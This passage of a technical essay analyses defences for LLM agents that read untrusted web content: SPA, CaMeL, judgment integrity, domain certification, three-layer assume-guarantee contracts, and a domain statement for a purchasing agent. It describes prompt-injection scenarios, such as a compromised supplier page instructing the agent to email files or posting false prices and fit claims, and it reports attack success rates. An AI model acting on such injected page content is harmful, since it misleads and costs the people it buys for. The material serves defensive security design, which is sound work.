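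SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description of it, such as "invoice from Acme". The planner writes one complete plan per request, and a program checks the labels throughout the plan before running any of it. If the check fails, SPA stops without letting the planner try again, because repeated attempts might eventually produce a harmful plan that passes.

Against SPA, the attack that Girrens and Wang used never succeeded on AgentDojo and succeeded 0.2% of the time on a version with several requests in a row. But SPA, like CaMeL with its policies on, lost nearly half of its useful work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 53.0% of the AgentDojo tasks without SPA but only 29.0% with it. On the other version, SPA reduced the share from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks mostly rejected plans in which an important action depended on outside data, as it does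 in many ordinary tasks.

### Judgment integrity

A seller can influence a purchase without causing any forbidden action. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper from May 2026, calls the missing property judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the data that the agent has to read and J(q, d) its decision. If δ is a change to the data that is irrelevant to the task, judgment integrity requires

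J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

A change is irrelevant if it does not alter the answer that a correct reasoner would give. For example, adding the sentence "leading experts regard this as the best work in the field" to a scientific paper does not improve the research, so it should not raise the score that a reviewing agent gives the paper.

Label tracking does not provide this property because a label records where a value came from, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Suppose a user asks for the most reliable filter, and boastful text on one page changes the quarantined model's choice from supplier A to supplier B. Both answers are labeled "untrusted" and both suppliers are on the approved list, so either order passes the policy and the checks cannot detect the change.

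The position paper therefore rates CaMeL as giving no protection for judgment. It also rates CaMeL as fully enforcing its data-flow rules, which looks too generous given the leak that Garby and colleagues found.

The definition leaves unclear whether the agent may act on a false price. A false price of 12 euros changes what a careful reader of the page would conclude, so it may count as relevant, in which case the agent is free to act on it. If the correct answer instead means the filter that is really cheapest, the agent has to ignore the false price, which it can do only if it knows the real one. An agent can also have judgment integrity without good judgment, since one that always picks supplier A satisfies the equation.

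A developer can reduce the problem by giving the model less to judge. In the filter plan, ordinary code compares the prices, so praise for a product can affect the three values that the quarantined model extracts from each page, but not the comparison. This works for finding the cheapest product but not the most reliable one, because judging reliability requires weighing evidence. The paper describes stronger guarantees for that kind of decision as an open problem.

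### Limiting what a model may write

The methods so far restrict an agent's actions, whereas Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, restrict what a language model can write. They had in mind company chatbots that should stay on topic, such as a health adviser that should never help with tax fraud. Their guarantee holds for every prompt, so for an agent it would hold for every possible context, including all 19,000 tokens of third-party content.

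Let F be a set of forbidden responses and L(y | x) the probability that the model writes response y when given prompt x. The model has a domain certificate of ε if, for every prompt x and every y in F,

L(y | x) ≤ ε

To achieve this, Emde and colleagues add a second model G, the guide, which they train only on text from the permitted domain. Their algorithm, VALID, lets the main model propose a response y of N tokens and accepts it only if

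log₂ (L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where k sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, the main model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. A response can get through only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and it has at most T chances. The probability that the whole system M produces y is therefore

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

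The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide never receives it, so no wording in the prompt can raise this limit.

If the guide assigns a forbidden 20-token response an average probability of 1 in 1,024 per token, the limit with k = 5 and T = 4 is 2⁻⁹⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁰. If the guide instead assigns each token a probability of 1 in 4, as it might for a routine order message, the formula gives 2⁶², which is far above 1, so the certificate doesn't restrict that response.

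The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, so the probability of producing at least one of them can be higher. Emde and colleagues compute it for a finite sample because nobody can list every forbidden response. They suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one bad response a year. If the sample contains 1,000 responses that each reach this limit, the service could produce about 315 of them a year. A strict guarantee for the whole set of forbidden responses would need a smaller ε or a sum over all its members.

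The larger limitation is that a response can be on topic and wrong. "Order the filter from supplier B for 480 euros" is within a purchasing agent's domain even if supplier A offers the same part for 180 euros. The guide does not receive the prices, so it cannot tell that the order is a bad one. Withholding retrieved text from the guide makes the certificate robust against hostile text, but it also means the guide cannot check the response against reliable text.

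### Policies and tools as assumptions

All of these guarantees have Lamport's form E ⇒ M and depend on other parts of the system working correctly, so a sceptic could say that they only replace one assumption with another. For the filter purchase, E includes a correct list of suppliers, correct labels and an order program that charges the amount it reports. If any of these is wrong, the guarantee about third-party content may not hold.

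The objection is right about the form, but these assumptions are much easier to meet than "every page is honest", because a seller who can rewrite a page overnight still cannot rewrite the order program. The developer can write down the list of suppliers, test the order program, detect changes to either, and refuse orders after a change. The assumptions therefore pass the four tests for a domain condition, at least when the developer controls the components.

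Policies are harder to get right than the software that enforces them, which can follow a bad policy perfectly. For example, if a policy allows orders only from approved suppliers and one of them is a marketplace, an order may go to any of its sellers. Someone also has to write and maintain rules for every tool, which CaMeL's developers list among its main limitations. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, was nervous about leaving this work to ordinary users.

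The objection is strongest for tools that outsiders supply. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but many agents load descriptions that strangers wrote. For those agents, the guarantee depends on what these third-party descriptions contain. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions until the plan is complete, but it often fails to match the plan to the available tools.

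Hiding a tool's description also does not prevent the tool from doing harm. A sandbox can limit which files and servers the tool may use, but not what it does within those limits. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of published skills had a vulnerability, so a developer who lets an agent install skills freely has little reason to assume they are safe.

The user's request is another trusted input that can contain outside text. If a user pastes a paragraph from a supplier's page into the request, that paragraph has the same authority as the user's own words, and the planner will read it before writing the plan.

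A company has to trust fewer components if it enforces its most important limits twice. If its bank declines any card payment above 500 euros, the cap holds even when the order program is faulty, although the bank can't check whether the filter fits.

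## Writing a domain statement for an agent that reads the web

A developer who has chosen approved sites, typed fields and a spending cap still has to write them down as a domain statement. At least three published proposals include a format for this. The proposals differ in how they handle third-party content, and none includes conditions that the content must meet.

### Where the proposals put third-party content

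Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the operational design domain from vehicles to AI systems in general. She argued that auditors were assessing general-purpose models without specifying what the models were for, which left the auditors with too many risks to manage. Aviation authorities approve a particular design under particular requirements rather than certifying "generic" aircraft, and Khlaaf likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

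Her domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" or attack surface, legally protected characteristics such as age, and the assets at stake. The vector category has many items, including training data, test data, input data and APIs. A page the purchasing agent reads would count as input data, so an assessor has to consider it, but the taxonomy sets no condition the page must meet.

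The assessor then lists hazards and rates each by severity and likelihood. One hazard for the purchasing agent is that a seller's page leads it to overpay. The 500-euro cap limits the overpayment and therefore its severity. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of scope because researchers have yet to develop the methods it needs.

She also explains why hardware failure rates are a poor model for software. Engineers can measure the average time between hardware failures because parts fail at random, but software fails systematically, since a design flaw causes a failure whenever the right input arrives. A hostile page's author also decides when that input arrives.

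*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) builds on Jackson's account of requirements and proposes an "Agentic Job Description", modelled on a new employee's contract. It covers the agent's mission, workplace, scope of authority, background information and method of evaluation. In one example, an agent arranges a business trip. It may make provisional bookings and draft payments within company limits, but must block anything against company policy, such as an unauthorised business-class seat. It then watches the mailbox for the e-ticket and asks the user to approve the itinerary.

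Following Jackson, Park distinguishes causal surroundings, which react predictably, from people, who can refuse a request, and from stored information such as manuals. Airline and hotel booking systems count as causal. This is reasonable when the question is whether a booking goes through, but the system's response may also contain a description that the hotel wrote. The e-ticket or voucher confirms that a booking exists, but not that the hotel is as close to the meeting as it claimed. Web text fits none of the three types well, because it is stored information that its writers can change in response to the agent.

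Park's agent saves confirmed results and uses them in later tasks. Park claims that repeating this cycle makes the agent converge on what the user requires. However, the paper gives the convergence as a formula without deriving it, and its two case studies include no experiment. The claim also depends on confirmation catching errors. If the user approves an itinerary based on a false description, the agent saves the description as confirmed and uses it in the next task.

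### Contracts in three layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) connect the domain more closely to what the system guarantees. They divide the safety checks into three layers, each with an assumption A and a guarantee Γ that holds with some probability. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

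| Layer | What it checks | Care robot | Possible equivalent for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The plan, before the agent observes the world | Rejects visits during rest periods | Rejects a plan with two orders |
| Operational | Whether the current state of the world is inside the domain | Blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure | Checks page addresses and formats |
| Functional | Each action as it happens | Limits the force of the arm | Checks each order against the cap |

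The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next:

Γ_U ⇒ A_O and Γ_O ⇒ A_F

The user layer guarantees that the plan visits only authorised rooms, and the operational layer relies on this. The operational layer guarantees that the robot is inside its domain and below a maximum speed, and the functional layer relies on that to guarantee no collisions. Reports travel in the other direction, so if someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports the obstacle and the user layer can make a new plan.

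The domain itself is a certified subset of all the states the world might be in:

W_ODD ⊆ W

The robot estimates the current state from its sensors, and a fixed rule determines whether that state is in the subset. Bensalem and colleagues describe the states along five dimensions, none of which is third-party text: physical layout, what the sensors can detect, context such as the time of day, authorisation, and social norms.

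Since web pages are part of the world, a developer could write the domain statement to certify only the states in which every page the agent opens is honest. But the rule can use only what the agent observes. A robot can learn from the care home's own records that Room 15 is closed, while the purchasing agent may have only the seller's page for checking whether the seller's price is true.

The operational layer also sets what Bensalem and colleagues call an autonomy envelope, which consists of a level of autonomy, a set of permitted tools and a maximum time before the next checkpoint. The envelope is more useful for web text because a program can remove the ordering tool as soon as the agent opens an unapproved page, without judging what the page says.

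The paper's title claims that three layers are necessary. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the agent needs permission before it acts, can observe the world only once it is there, and has no movements to check until it moves. A single component could run all three checks in turn, but they count this as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes their claim almost impossible to refute. Keeping the checks separate is still good practical advice, because otherwise testers can't measure each one on its own.

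### Probabilities, drift and objections

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the overall safety of the robot with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. Whatever the dependence between the layers, the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

A tester who knows how well each layer does after the earlier ones have succeeded can multiply these conditional probabilities instead. With assumed values of 0.94 and 0.96 for the second and third layers, the result is

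0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

The paper has another formula that developers should avoid. It starts with the first bound and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, assumed to be 2% per pair, which gives 0.83. Bensalem and colleagues present this as a lower bound, but it is higher than the exact value of 0.826 that they calculate from the same inputs. The result is too high because the formula doesn't subtract the 0.4% chance that all three layers fail at once.

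One weak layer is hard to make up for. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the first bound falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 raises the bound only to 0.73. For a web agent, a condition on page content would belong in the operational layer.

None of these probabilities is known for a real agent. Each step in a run depends on earlier steps, errors in the separate estimates add up, and a language model used in several layers may fail in all of them at once. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their bounds a target for certification and do not claim that they can yet be used to certify a system. The purchasing agent is less vulnerable to shared failures because its order program contains no language model.

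Drift is another open problem. An ordinary contract provides no guarantee once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would like "robust" contracts, under which a small violation weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. A corridor slightly darker than the tested ones would then make the robot only slightly less safe. This requires measuring how far a situation is from the permitted ones, and they acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for the meanings that language models handle.

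Even with robust contracts, the system would need a monitor to detect when it has left the domain altogether. Developers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities after sustained drift or a change of model.

Bensalem and colleagues regard safety training as a complement to contracts and doubt that training alone can meet the demands of certification. They prefer yes-or-no guarantees where achievable, but think a whole system needs probabilistic ones because models sample their output and sensors make errors. A purchasing agent can have both, with a strict cap on the price and a probabilistic guarantee that it chooses the right part.

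They concede that three checks in a row take time, and limit their proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to allow for them. They also concede that a system that blocks every action would count as safe. They hope that the conflict between safety and usefulness is manageable in practice, since a defence called VeriGuard stopped nearly all attacks without much loss of completed tasks. The results for SPA are less encouraging, since it lost nearly half of its completed tasks.

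### When the content is usually honest

For the purchasing agent, the arithmetic needs only two figures. Let A mean that the content in a task is accurate and honest, and G that the task ends safely. Then

P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A) ≥ P(A) × P(G | A)

If the assumption holds in 99.5% of tasks and the guarantee then holds in 99.9% of those, the result is

0.995 × 0.999 = 0.994005

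At least 99.4% of tasks are safe. The share may be higher, because some tasks with bad content end well. In 1,000 tasks, the company should expect at most about six failures, five of them from tasks with bad content. Even an agent that never failed on the other tasks would raise the bound only to 99.5%.

If the agent makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent test purchases on pages that people have checked, the developer can support the 99.9% figure. The test includes no pages chosen to defeat the agent, because the assumption excludes them.

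The 99.5% figure depends on what other people do. Suppose the company reviews 10,000 past purchases and finds false or hostile content in 50. The review probably missed some cases, and it covers only content written before people had much reason to target the agent.

If the agent compares the same five supplier pages for every purchase, one attacker who alters a single page makes the assumption false in every task until someone repairs it. During that time P(A) is zero, and so is the lower bound. If the page stays false for two of the year's 200 working days, the yearly average falls only from 99.5% to about 98.5%, so the company can't tell from the average that every purchase on those two days was exposed.

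Bensalem and colleagues cite a result in which leading models without a dedicated monitor failed to detect 12.24% of requests outside their domain, and 70.72% after adversarial rewording. Their own figure of 0.90 for the operational layer is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to get past it. The percentages are for user requests and do not carry over to web pages, but an estimate from ordinary pages would also fail to account for deliberate evasion. A larger sample would not help, because it cannot include decisions that page authors have yet to make. The developer can, however, write the domain statement so that less depends on the unknown figure.

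### A statement for the purchasing agent

The statement below is for a company that last paid 180 euros for the filter. "Software" means an ordinary program can check or enforce the clause in every task.

| Part | Clause | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted requests | 1a. The user asks for one item from the company's parts list. | Software |
| | 1b. The user wrote the request and pasted no outside text into it. | Trust in the user |
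| 2. Permitted sources and forms | 2a. For an order, the agent reads only the product pages of five approved suppliers, at listed addresses. | Software |
| | 2b. Only a price in cents, a stock status and a fit (yes, no or unknown) pass from each page to the code that chooses. | Software |
| | 2c. For a wider search, the agent may open any public page, but it can then only write a shortlist for the user. | Software |
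| | 2d. The agent loads no skills, outside tool descriptions or notes from earlier tasks. | Software |
| 3. Promised for any content | 3a. Each request leads to at most one order, from one of the five suppliers, for at most 500 euros, using payment details from the company's records. | Software |
| | 3b. Orders total at most 2,000 euros a month. | Software |
| | 3c. The agent sends out no company files, because it has no tool that opens them. | Software |
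| 4. Promised under an assumption | 4a. Assumption: all five pages give the true price, stock and fit, and contain nothing meant to steer a model. | Trust in the suppliers |
| | 4b. Promise: the agent orders the cheapest part that fits in at least 99.9% of tasks. | Trust in 3,000 test purchases |
| 5. Response to a failed check | 5a. If a request, address or format check fails, the program places no order and tells the user why. | Software |
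| | 5b. If the chosen price differs from the last price paid by more than 20%, the program asks the user. | Software, then the user's judgement |
| | 5c. If the bank's charge differs from the order, or the part does not fit, the company suspends the supplier until someone finds the cause. | Software for the charge, trust in staff for the part |

Part 3 limits what malicious instructions can achieve. The statement does not promise that the agent will ignore them, because no program could check that promise. Clause 2c is an autonomy envelope in the sense of Bensalem and colleagues. It lets the company look for a sixth supplier without letting a stranger's page cause an order.

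A user might still copy a sentence from the shortlist into a new request, which would break clause 1b without any program detecting it. Clauses 1a and 3a would then limit what the agent could buy and from whom.

Clause 4a fails one of the four tests of a domain condition because the agent cannot recognise when the clause has stopped being true. Clause 4b therefore describes how competent the agent is with honest suppliers and does not protect the company against dishonest ones.

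### What happens on a compromised page

Suppose an attacker steals a supplier's password and edits its product page. The page's address hasn't changed, so the check in clause 2a still passes, but the assumption in clause 4a is now false. What happens next depends on the edit.

| What the attacker writes | What the agent does | Largest direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to email the company's price list | Cannot comply, because it has no access to the list | None |
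| A price of 12 euros | Asks the user, because the price is below 144 euros | 12 euros, if the user approves |
| "Out of stock", on the page with the cheapest genuine offer of 180 euros | Buys from the next supplier, for up to 216 euros without asking | 36 euros more than necessary |
| A price of 150 euros and a false statement that the filter fits | Orders the wrong filter | 150 euros, and a delay |

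In the last case, every automatic check passes. The company finds out when the filter arrives, and clause 5c then stops further orders from that supplier. If deliveries are slow, the agent could place 13 such orders in a month before the 2,000-euro limit stops it.

The developer can improve the statement by having the agent check the fit in a frozen copy of the manufacturer's manual instead of on the supplier's page. The attacker then can't mislead the agent about which part number fits. The supplier can still send the wrong part, which a clause about what the agent reads can't prevent.

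### Who answers for the assumption

If the company pays 150 euros for a useless filter, someone has to bear the loss. Park argues that organisations should stop blaming such failures on the AI and look for missing information, knowledge that did not match reality, or poor criteria for success. Park holds managers and engineers responsible for these. This works well for the software clauses, since the developer is at fault if the order program accepts an order for 501 euros. It works less well for clause 4a, because the developer and the company may both have done their jobs properly before a thief changed the page.

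The company can settle this with its suppliers in advance. Each supplier could agree to honour the prices on its page and take back parts that do not fit. The supplier would then have a reason to protect its password, and the company would have someone to claim from. The company has no such agreement with people who publish on the open web.

The EU's AI Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" on the basis of which the system produces an output (Article 3(33), as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A page that an agent downloads seems to fit this definition. Article 26(4), in the European Commission's text, requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data".

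A deployer that approves five suppliers controls which pages the agent reads, but not what is on them. It may have to show that these suppliers are a sensible choice, but probably not that each price is true, and a false price can still be relevant. A deployer that lets its agent read the open web has less control and so seems to have less to show under this paragraph, although its users face more risk.

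Other paragraphs of Article 26 partly close this gap. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may create certain risks, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider could include a domain statement in the instructions, and a deployer who ignored its limits would then risk breaching the Act.

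Article 15(5) covers the cybersecurity of the system itself. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of all three provisions unchanged but added a rule on compliance. Under this rule, high-risk systems that meet certain conditions in a separate EU regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act, are treated as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

The amendment also postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The definition of input data has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 15 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

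An agent that buys filters for a small company is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, so a recruiter's CV-scoring agent, like the one in David C's example, probably would be. The recruiter controls which CVs the agent reads, but not what is in them.

The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and third parties that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A company that sells the provider a price feed could fall under this rule. Someone who wrote a page that an agent happens to open almost certainly does not, so under these provisions nobody has to make clause 4a true for the open web.
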